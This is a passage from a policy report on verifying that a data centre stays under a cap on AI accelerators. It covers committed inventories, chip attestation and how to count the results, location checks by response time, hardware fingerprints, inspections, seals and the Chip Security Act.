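Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites and weapons at the start of negotiations, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a target list. Under the scheme, which they call an escrow, a state commits to the whole declaration at the start and reveals it site by site as talks advance. Glaser and Philippe had earlier explored the idea in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) for agreements that limit the total number of warheads, a case closer to a cap on accelerators.

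The escrow uses a Merkle tree, a structure that turns many commitments into one. Site A's operator would hash each entry with a separate random number, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until a single value, the root, remained. The regulator would at first receive only the root. A tree with 13 levels of pairing has room for 2¹³ = 8,192 entries, which happens to equal Site A's cap. The operator would use 8,000 places for accelerators and commit to the value "empty" in the other 192.

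To reveal the entry for server 0412, slot 3, the operator gives the regulator the entry, its random number and 13 other hashes, one from each level. The regulator uses them to recompute the root. The 13 hashes take up 416 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the regulator learns nothing from them about the other 7,999 accelerators. If the regulator accepts only proofs with exactly 13 levels, the operator cannot have committed to more than 8,192 entries.

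In the North Korean version, each place in the tree corresponds to one of 151,200 grid points covering the country. Most of the places contain a commitment to nothing, since outside estimates put the number of sites at 100 to 200. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether the declaration had included it. A data centre could use rack positions in the same way. If Site A's racks had room for 2,000 servers, the 16,000 slots would fit in a tree with 14 levels. An inspector who found accelerators in a supposedly empty rack could then demand the matching entries and check whether the operator had listed them before the visit.

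The operator can also divide each entry into layers. For Site A, the outer layer could contain the identifier, model and status, and the inner layer the position, cluster and owner. A full electronic check requires the operator to open every outer layer, because the regulator cannot match an attestation result to an identifier it cannot see. The operator would open the inner layer only for servers that inspectors visit. The commitment therefore cannot hide how many accelerators Site A has, but it can hide much of the information about how the company arranges them and who owns them.

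Site A's operator and the regulator could choose which entries to inspect by agreeing on a public source of random numbers that appear only after the digest has arrived, so that neither could steer the selection. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) describes how a state could use public random numbers to select the missile silos that it then shows to be empty. Philippe and colleagues note that American confidence would grow faster if inspectors could pick sites at random, although North Korea might prefer to start with the sites already known.

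For quarterly reports, the operator can sign each list's digest together with a hash of the previous signed digest. If the operator later replaced an old list, the hash in the next report would no longer match.

### Running the challenge and counting the answers

An hour is a reasonable window for Site A. Sending 8,000 challenges in an hour means sending a little over two per second, and an operator would struggle to remove a server, drive it to another site and reinstall it in that time.

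Matching requires some care because an accelerator has several identifiers. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence inventory report gives the serial numbers and software identifiers of a server's GPUs, and each GPU's attestation result contains another identifier, the *ueid*. The regulator should match on the *ueid* and keep the serial number for inspectors. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a bug, since fixed, made Fleet Intelligence report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, so a regulator who matched on serial numbers alone would have found false duplicates.

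If the verifier accepts only the keys of declared devices, it should still log any genuine accelerators it rejects, because they count toward the site's total.

In the challenge at Site A, 7,840 accelerators match the list and pass. Another 64 pass the identity check but fail the software comparison, and 96 do not respond. The regulator then finds 12 unlisted accelerators responding from slots where the listed ones do not. Records show that the operator replaced the old units and sent them away.

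| Result | Devices | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, pass | 7,840 | 7,840 | 7,840 |
| On the list, fail the software comparison | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Not on the list, answer as replacements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| On the list, replaced and gone from the site | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| On the list, silent and unexplained | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| **Total present** | | **7,916** | **8,000** |

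In total, 7,916 distinct accelerators have responded to attestation requests. The total is 8,000 only if the 84 listed accelerators that have not responded, without explanation, are all present. Neither total includes accelerators that are unlisted and have not responded, so the regulator needs a separate search to find them.

### Resolving the exceptions

The 64 failures do not affect the count, because each accelerator signed with the right key. The attestation result records which measurements did not match. If all 64 accelerators are in eight servers and have the same mismatch, the operator has probably missed those servers in a driver update. The operator's maintenance log should confirm this, and the regulator can repeat the challenge after the update. A mismatch in only one accelerator is a better reason to send an inspector.

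A missing report is harder to interpret, although many of the possible causes are innocent. Someone may have switched a server off for repair, or a network link may have failed. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a hung driver could stop the agent from reporting, and before version 1.4 a server's first report could be blocked if the management software failed to detect a single GPU. One such fault might have hidden eight accelerators. A GPU can also fall "off the bus", which means the server has lost contact with it.

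If some servers don't answer a challenge, the regulator should first ask the operator to restart them, then send a new one. If any still don't answer, it can compare repair tickets with the inventory report, which shows when each server was first enrolled in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service and when the operator removed it, if it did. Removing a server an hour before the challenge is more suspicious than opening a repair ticket three weeks before. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the user can change this, so the rule should set a minimum retention period.

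The dashboard's "last seen" time is weaker evidence because it shows only when the agent on the operator's server last checked in. An early version also kept showing some GPUs as "up" after certain serious errors. An inspector may have to go to the declared position and read the serial number. If the accelerator still works, the inspector can have it moved to a healthy server and challenged there. If it no longer works, the inspector can only record that it is present and attach a tag.

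Most replacements are probably innocent, such as when a technician swaps a faulty unit before anyone updates the list. The regulator adds the new accelerator to the count at once but removes the old one only with evidence that it has left the site. If the 12 old units at Site A were still in a storeroom, they would count as broken accelerators and the highest total would be 8,012. The evidence should come from the recipient, such as a receipt from the manufacturer's repair centre, because an operator could report a working accelerator as faulty and install it somewhere else. An unlisted accelerator that replaces nothing adds one to the total and makes the declaration false, unless the change log shows that it arrived after the operator finalized the list.

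The remaining 84 cannot push Site A over its cap, since the highest total already includes them. Like devices that fail, they stay in that total until someone proves they have left the site. The regulator should still look for them, because 84 accelerators would fill ten servers elsewhere.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material in a similar way. A state reports the opening inventory, adds and subtracts the changes, compares the resulting book figure with a physical inventory, and enters the difference as "material unaccounted for". For Site A, the book figure is 8,000, the confirmed figure is 7,916 and the difference is 84. Measurement error can explain part of a difference in a plant that processes powders or liquids, but accelerators come in whole units, so each of the 84 needs its own explanation.

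### Duplicate identifiers and simultaneous challenges

The same identifier can appear twice at one site because of a copying error or because the operator reinstalled a server and enrolled it again. The regulator counts the accelerator once and has the operator correct the list. When two sites list the same identifier, the usual innocent cause is a transfer that only one of them has recorded. The transfer notice should show which site's total includes the accelerator.

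If two sites return valid answers for the same accelerator and it was not transferred between them, one site may be relaying challenges to the other or, worse, the accelerator's private key may have been copied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that someone who extracts a chip's private key can make other chips pose as that chip. With an inspector at each site, the operator can shut down the two servers in turn. If each server still answers while the other is off, the key exists in two places, and the regulator should stop trusting it and count every accelerator the inspectors find. If shutting down one server stops both from answering, that server contains the only accelerator that answers.

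Comparing identifiers across sites works properly only if the lists describe the same moment. Suppose Site A's operator also runs Site B, which has the same cap, and owns 16,400 accelerators. The two caps total 16,384, so if all the accelerators are at these sites, at least one site is in breach. But if Site A reports for 31 March and Site B for 7 April, the operator can keep 50 servers at Site B on the first date and at Site A on the second. Each list then accurately shows 8,000 accelerators, and neither includes the 400 in the servers that moved. If both lists had to describe the same date, the operator would have to include those 400 and admit a breach, or sign a false declaration.

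If the sites' lists have different dates, an operator can also count the same accelerators twice, by including 1,000 of them on Site A's list and then on Site B's a week later. The operator then seems to have accounted for 16,000 accelerators when only 15,000 distinct ones have responded, and 1,000 that it bought could be somewhere else. The IAEA is aware of this method from nuclear inspections, where a state might borrow material from another facility while inspectors are present. Attestation makes borrowing harder because a borrowed accelerator reports its own identifier rather than the missing one's, but it does not prevent a unit from appearing on two lists with different dates.

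The regulator should collect the digests from all of an operator's sites before challenging any site, and then challenge all the sites in the same hour. If the sites are in different countries, the regulators have to agree on a date and compare the opened identifiers. They cannot find duplicates by comparing sealed entries, because the same accelerator produces a different hash with each random number.

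### Virtual partitions and chips that cannot attest

Software can divide one accelerator into several virtual devices for different users, up to seven on an H100. If Site A's operator divided the 160 accelerators in 20 servers this way, a tool that counted virtual devices would find 1,120 in those servers and 8,960 across the site, well above the cap. An operator could also pass off partitions as separate accelerators to support invented entries in the declared list. The regulator avoids both problems by counting the distinct hardware keys that sign the answers.

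Older chips such as the A100 and L40 appear in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence without attestation, and some accelerators cannot attest at all. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a regime might retrofit such hardware or phase it out gradually. In the meantime, inspectors can record the identifiers on the chips and compare them with the declared inventory.

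Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the expected chips. If *N* is the number of declared servers, *d* the number of false entries among them and *n* the size of the sample, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose none of Site A's accelerators could attest and 40 of its 1,000 declared servers did not exist. A sample of 72 servers would include at least one of the 40 about 95 per cent of the time. If only five servers were fictitious, the chance would be about 31 per cent. The committed list suits this kind of check. The operator commits to all 8,000 entries, the public random numbers select 72 servers, and the operator opens only the 576 entries for those servers.

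Counting would still not reveal dummies, which the IAEA includes among the ways to conceal missing nuclear items. An operator could put the right label on a weaker card or an empty housing, so inspectors should switch on some of the sampled servers and time a known calculation, and perhaps send one or two accelerators to a laboratory.

At a site where only some accelerators can attest, the regulator should record separately how many answered a challenge, how many an inspector saw, and how many are known only from the operator's declaration. If 6,000 of Site A's accelerators could attest and 2,000 could not, a record of "8,000 verified" would hide the fact that inspectors had seen only a sample of the 2,000.

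## Checking that the attested accelerators are at the declared site

After the challenge at Site A, the regulator knows that 7,916 distinct accelerators exist, but some of them could be in another data centre. The regulator can check by timing the answers from a distance or by sending equipment or people to the site.

### Location by response time

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. A challenge and its answer make a return trip. If a trusted server receives a signed answer *t* milliseconds after sending the challenge, the device is therefore no farther away than

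*d* = 150 × *t* kilometres.

Researchers call the trusted server a landmark because its position is known. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends this method for enforcing export controls. The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

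Suppose a landmark stands 40 km from Site A and receives an accelerator's answer after 2 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the return trip takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Network equipment and the accelerator's signing take the other 1.6 milliseconds. The landmark measures only the total time, so the bound has to assume that the signal was travelling for all of it at the full speed of light, which puts the accelerator within 300 km. If the nearest border is 350 km from the landmark, the accelerator is in the right country. But a circle of that radius covers about 283,000 square kilometres, more than the United Kingdom, and the accelerator could be in any building inside it.

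Placing the accelerator within 300 metres of a landmark would require the whole exchange, including signing, to finish in 0.002 milliseconds. Adding landmarks shrinks the area where their circles overlap, but only up to a point, because the signing time enlarges every circle by the same amount. The regulator could subtract the shortest known signing time from the measured time, but an operator who found a way to sign 0.1 milliseconds faster could then keep the chip 15 km farther away than the bound allows.

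A slow answer proves nothing, because an operator can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and congestion make delay a less reliable measure of distance, and describes using each landmark's past measurements to find the most likely location instead of calculating a maximum distance. That would give a better estimate for an honest operator, but a dishonest one could shift the estimate by delaying some answers or by leasing a private fibre link that is faster than the ordinary internet. The maximum distance would still be correct in both cases, so a regulator who expects evasion should rely on it.

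### Measured accuracy and cost

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried the method on rented GPUs. For a B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. One probe reported a physically impossible time, apparently because its registered position was wrong, and they discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The tightest single bound was 79 km, from a probe that got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

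The results were worse where landmarks were sparse. For an older V100, the estimate was within 270 km of the declared site. In an earlier run with 30 landmarks, the tightest bound was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out that a machine said to be in Sofia was in Reykjavik.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Alpay and Alpay assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, which gives 100 km per millisecond. Radio links are faster, and at 150 km per millisecond the 79 km bound becomes about 119 km. The probes also timed a reply from the server's network port, not a signed answer from the GPU, which would have taken longer. A relay near the landmark could therefore answer the timing test while the GPU works somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay argue that their certificate prevents this because it also contains a fingerprint of the GPU. But they measured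 the fingerprint and the network delay separately, so the fingerprint does not show which machine answered the probes.

A landmark network would be cheap compared with the hardware it monitors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. An early demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, according to Transformer, so the cost could be lower.

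The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET judged location methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only response timing and physical inspection qualified. It expects a timing system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to produce useful leads, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. In an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), a co-author of the report says that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In every one, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

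That result applies to smuggling, where the question is usually whether a chip has left the country, but not to a site cap. If Site A's operator moved 1,000 accelerators to an undeclared building 20 km away, timing from distant landmarks would probably never detect the move, however little each check cost.

### Placing an accelerator inside the building

The regulator can place a landmark near the accelerators by installing a small sealed computer, called a verifier box, inside the fence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to a device could locate it very precisely. Signing time again limits the precision. If an accelerator takes 1 millisecond to sign, the formula gives a bound of 150 km on its distance from the box, even when both are in the same room.

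The box would therefore have to measure how long the declared accelerators normally take to respond and look for extra delay. If their response times varied by no more than 0.1 milliseconds, the box could detect a fibre link to a building more than 10 km away, because the return trip would add at least that much, but it could not detect a link to a building across the road. Chip makers could improve on this with firmware that lets the accelerator return a few unpredictable bits almost instantly and sign the record afterwards. If a box cost as much as one of the $25,000 landmarks, the cost at Site A would be about $3 per accelerator each year. An inspector would have to install the box and seal it in place, since a box that the operator could move would be weak evidence of location.

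An inspector beside the rack can establish much more. At server 0412, the inspector disconnects the outside network, plugs in a laptop and sends a fresh nonce to each of the eight accelerators. An accelerator in another town cannot answer unless someone has hidden a radio link in the server. A valid answer therefore links each identifier to a server in a known position, and the inspector does not need to time the responses.

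If we assume that each server takes ten minutes to check, all 1,000 would take 167 hours, or about five working days for four inspectors. The 72 servers in the random sample described earlier would take 12 hours. The operator would object mainly to the interruption, because disconnecting one server can stop a job that is running across thousands of accelerators. Inspectors could check the servers during planned maintenance, although that would give the operator some influence over the order in which they are checked.

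Reading serial numbers is quicker than attesting a running chip but provides weaker evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Reading the labels alone would not have revealed the alleged swap. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the company's representatives against a list supplied in advance, testing that the equipment works, and examining the stickers for tampering. They suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a running chip as confirmation.

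Once the inspector has confirmed server 0412, they can seal its case shut and seal it to the rack. A seal is a tag or wire with a unique mark that nobody can remove and replace without leaving traces, so intact seals later show that the eight accelerators are still where the inspector found them. Repairs would break some seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, Site A would replace 36 accelerators a year, few enough for an inspector or a camera to record each replacement.

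### Hardware fingerprints

Even a challenge issued beside the rack assumes that the private key is still inside the right accelerator. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design its confidential-computing protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access. They propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy as a file.

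The test makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, and the list of results over many rounds is the fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called the seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the chip goes into use, the verifier records its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, the verifier sends one of those seeds, compares the new result with the stored ones, and never uses that seed again.

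Tee and Happel ran the test on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and 100 per cent of the time when they took the better match of two runs (the lower bound of the confidence interval was 98.5 per cent). All 24 GPUs were the same model, which makes this better evidence than Alpay and Alpay's perfect score on two GPUs of different models.

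Site A has 8,000 accelerators, more than 300 times as many. An error rate of 1.2 per cent would produce 96 wrong matches in a round, and the rate might rise with so many more similar chips to confuse. The regulator could instead check whether each chip matches the fingerprint stored for it, which is easier. Tee and Happel say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints remain stable after transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an adversary could simulate a chip or speed up the test.

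Fingerprint tests are poorly suited to checking location by response time, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back. A verifier could subtract the expected run time, but a variation of only 1 per cent would leave 29 milliseconds unexplained, enough for light to reach a site about 4,350 km away and return. The test is better done beside the rack, where an inspector can see which machine is running it. Preparation would take longer than the test. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the trial, a year's supply of daily seeds would need about 2.4 hours of measurement on each accelerator.

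### Precision, intrusion and cost compared

Two other methods, video and return requests, don't require a visit. With video, the regulator watches through fixed cameras or directs an employee who carries a camera through the halls. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms as moderately effective, because software can now generate a false live feed. They recommend using cameras that sign their footage and giving unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. With a return request, the regulator names a serial number at random, and the operator must ship that accelerator to an office within 24 to 48 hours.

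Experts disagree about return requests. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly, but CSET ranks mail-in inspections below response timing. In Tavenner's interview, CSET finds that every method except timing and physical inspection falls short on security. The disagreement hardly matters for a site cap. An accelerator could reach the office from anywhere in the country within 24 hours, so its arrival does not show that it came from Site A.

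| Method | Precision | Demand on the operator | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing from distant landmarks | Tens to thousands of kilometres | Software and a network connection | $2.5–12.5 million a year for a whole network | Relays and extracted keys |
| Verifier box on the premises | A few kilometres, better with suitable firmware | A sealed device on the internal network | One box and an installation visit | Fast links to nearby buildings |
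| Challenge beside the rack | The server | Entry and a short interruption | About 10 minutes per server (assumed) | Extracted keys |
| Serial numbers | The slot | Entry, and opening servers | Inspectors' time | Copied labels and dummy servers |
| Seals | The server, after a first check | Limits on repairs | Return visits | Repairs that break seals |
| Video | The room or rack | Cameras in the halls | Equipment and remote staff | False footage |
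| Return request | Roughly the country | Removal of a working accelerator | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Copied serial numbers |
| Fingerprint | None alone; identifies the chip | A few seconds of computing time | Recording fingerprints in advance | Untested on large fleets |

All the methods that can show an accelerator is in a particular building require someone to enter the building at least once. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as a continuous first check and send inspectors when something looks wrong. For a site cap, inspectors should instead go first, to confirm at the racks that the accelerators are present and to seal the servers. Timing can then serve as a cheap alarm for large moves between visits.

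Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. This shows that the machines are together but not where they are. But if an inspector has confirmed that some of them are at Site A, the operator could not move the rest undetected.

### Accelerators without power

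None of the electronic methods works on an accelerator that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing begins only when a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot reveal a diversion during shipping or storage. Fingerprinting also requires a running chip. Site A's cap includes spares, broken units and units in transit, so the electronic methods cannot check every accelerator that counts toward it.

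Suppose Site A kept ten spare servers in a storeroom, with 80 accelerators in all. The regulator could have each server switched on to answer the inspector's challenge and then seal it in its crate. For broken accelerators, the inspector can rely only on the serial number, the appearance of the part and a seal.

Tracking devices can locate goods in transit. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, American authorities hid them in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker shows only its own location, so if someone removes the accelerators and sends the empty server on, the signal still arrives at the right address. The inspector therefore has to open the crate to check that the accelerators are inside.

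### NVIDIA's requirement and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's location feature became public in December 2025. TRT World reported that it would be optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use the resulting service, Fleet Intelligence. They must provide more information about their chips' locations for audits by the American government, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

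NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs but gave no total for comparison. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so 100,000 is probably a small part of what an export regulator needs to follow. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA will physically inspect equipment after delivery. The company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who refuse.

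It is also unclear how far an outsider could trust the location result. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, reports that the agent collects network delay, temperature and power use, all signed with the chip's certificate. According to NVIDIA's own documentation, however, the GPU's signature does not cover ordinary telemetry. A regulator should therefore ask whether the operator's machine or NVIDIA's server measures the delay, because the operator can alter measurements made on its own machine.

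The US Congress may soon require some form of location check for chip exports. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate added its version to the annual defence bill by amendment, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. In early December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

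The Chip Security Act does not prescribe one technology. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Its examples include response timing and periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) also lists sworn statements by companies. Some English reports call these statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to signatures from chips.

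The Commerce Department would have a year to choose among the mechanisms and require one, and to issue a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. The same text allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

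That choice matters for a site cap because on-site inventories would produce evidence about particular buildings, while timing would mostly produce evidence about countries. The Act would also cover only chips outside the United States, so it would not help check a data centre in Texas.

### The dispute over feasibility and backdoors

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond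 to requests to confirm Foster's account.

Foster has an interest in the outcome, and a private remark is weak evidence, but other evidence supports him. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available, Alpay and Alpay's trial located a GPU to within tens of kilometres, and NVIDIA now requires some customers to use such a system. Calling a country-level check "infeasible" is hard to defend. It is fairer to call it "untested", since nobody has published results from a large fleet whose operator was trying to cheat.

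China has objected to location features on chips, and its cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA over whether they could serve as backdoors that give the United States hidden access. NVIDIA said its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. Response timing requires neither, because the chip only has to sign an answer. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

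That clause answers the objection only for this bill. Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting. Foreign buyers can reasonably worry that location checks will lead to remote control, and Transformer reports the argument that such worries could push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Much of the concern is about who would receive the data. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A national regulator enforcing a site cap could go further and keep the verifier box, the inspectors' records and the stored fingerprints under its own control, so that no foreign government or manufacturer would receive any accelerator's location.

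## Checking that no undeclared accelerators are present

Suppose inspectors have now found all 8,000 listed accelerators inside Site A's fence, including the 84 that had not responded. This shows that the site has at least 8,000 accelerators, but checking compliance with the cap requires an upper bound, and the true total could still be 8,100, 8,300 or 12,000.

Repeating the attestation cannot reveal undeclared accelerators, because it only covers servers on the operator's list. Attestation could prove that Site A is over its cap, if 8,193 distinct accelerators answered from inside the fence, but it cannot prove that the site complies. With only 8,000 answers, the regulator needs other evidence to rule out 193 or more undeclared accelerators. Inspectors can search the site for them, a registry can show how many accelerators the operator could have obtained, and the power supply limits how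 many can run at once.

### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors have a similar problem when they attend a company's stock count. They pick items from the company's records and look for them in the warehouse, which tests whether the recorded goods exist. They also pick items in the warehouse and look for them in the records, which tests whether the records are complete. Auditors need both tests because a sample drawn from the records, however large, cannot include goods missing from the records.

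A regulator enforcing a cap has more reason to worry about completeness (whether the inventory lists every accelerator) than about existence (whether every listed accelerator exists), since an operator near the limit gains by leaving chips out. Financial auditors often worry more about existence, because a company that wants to look richer will overstate its stock.

Baker and colleagues explain that a thorough check of one property cannot make up for a poor check of the other, because an operator who wants to hide a violation will choose the route where detection is least likely. The chance that the whole system catches a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest check. If Site A's regulator attests all 8,000 accelerators perfectly but only walks through the halls for half an hour, its assurance against a breach is about what the walk alone would provide.

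Proposals for inspecting AI hardware differ in where the inspector starts. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory. This can reveal an undeclared chip if inspectors start with the chips on site and look for each one's identifier in the inventory.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from a list. That proposal concerns rules on large training runs: chips would occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of a prohibited run. In simplified form, if *q* is the share of the owner's chips that took part and *r* the chance that such a chip holds a usable trace, inspectors who want to catch the run with probability *p* need a sample of

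*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *qr*).

Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year, by an owner of 100,000 chips. But inspectors would draw this sample from a directory of who owns which chips, so they would never select a chip missing from it. The proposal therefore depends on monitoring the supply chain to make the directory complete.

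Shavit also suggests that operators could send the selected chips to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the data centre. This might suit a rule on training, but under a site cap it would remove most of the value of an inspection, because inspectors who never enter the building cannot notice an unlisted server.

The New START treaty, which limited the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, offers a precedent for counting on site. It provided for 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could confirm the number of warhead-carrying re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles and count the nuclear weapons on bombers. Wasil and colleagues consider these visits a suggestive model for data centres because they were few, highly structured and concerned with counting specific hardware. The comparison works well for counting inside a known place, but accelerators are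 harder to pick out than missiles or bombers because a server full of them can stand in a hall among hundreds of other machines.

### How many positions inspectors have to check

To check that the operator's list of servers at Site A is complete, inspectors choose occupied server positions at random. For each one, the operator must produce the matching entry from the list, which it fixed beforehand, and any server without an entry is undeclared.

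A breach at Site A takes at least 25 undeclared servers, one more than the margin allows, and the site would then have at least 1,025 occupied positions. The formula that applied earlier to fictitious entries, known as the hypergeometric formula, also gives the probability of finding at least one undeclared server, except that inspectors now draw the sample from the floor. If they check 115 positions, it is

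*P* = 1 − C(1000, 115) ÷ C(1025, 115),

or 95.1 per cent. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only declared servers. If the operator has brought in more than 25 extra servers, the probability is higher.

The size of the sample depends heavily on how close the declared number is to the cap:

| Declared accelerators | Undeclared servers needed for a breach | Positions to check for a 95 per cent chance |
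|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 25 | 115 |
| 8,096 | 13 | 210 |
| 8,160 | 5 | 462 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 974 |

At the ten minutes per server assumed earlier, an inspector would need about 19 hours to check 115 positions and about 162 hours to check 974. If Site A declared the full 8,192, sampling would save almost nothing over checking every position. A regulator could reasonably offer lighter inspections to operators who stay a few per cent below the cap.

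A sample of 115 positions tests whether the site complies with the cap, but it is too small to show that the operator's list is complete. If the operator had left a single server off the list, the sample would find it only about 11 per cent of the time, and the regulator would have to check 951 of the 1,001 positions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise when verification relies on sampling and approximation.

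The 95 per cent is the chance that the inspection catches a breach if there is one. The probability that a site which passes has complied is different, because it also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place.

### Reaching every position

The calculation assumes that inspectors can reach every position where an accelerator might be. Suppose the operator has put 13 of the 25 undeclared servers in a room that inspectors do not know about. Only 12 remain among the 1,012 positions inspectors can reach, and a sample of 115 finds at least one of them about 77 per cent of the time. If all 25 are in the hidden room, no sample will find them.

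Inspectors should therefore begin with the building. They can compare the site plan with the outside dimensions, trace power and network cables to their ends, and open every storeroom and shipping container inside the fence. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that a facility with the capacity of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. Two such containers would put Site A over its cap.

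A data centre also contains storage machines, network switches and ordinary servers, and a dishonest operator could describe a server full of accelerators as one of these. If Site A had 500 such machines and 25 of them were disguised accelerator servers, inspectors would have to sample from all 1,500 positions and make 169 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors need fewer random checks if they know where the declared servers are. After confirming those 1,000 at the racks, they can sample only from the other 500 machines, which cuts the number of random checks by two-thirds, to 56. The operator would have to reveal every declared server's position, whereas the layered commitment described earlier would let it keep most positions secret until an inspector asked about a particular one. Some operators might agree to this because fewer checks also mean fewer interruptions.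 But the regulator does have to confirm the declared servers first, or the operator could put an undeclared server in a declared one's place.

Inspectors need to search separately for accelerators that are not installed in racks. Spares count toward Site A's cap, and a check of the racks would miss 193 spares stored in boxes. Inspectors would have to count everything in the storeroom and open a random selection of the boxes labelled as containing other items.

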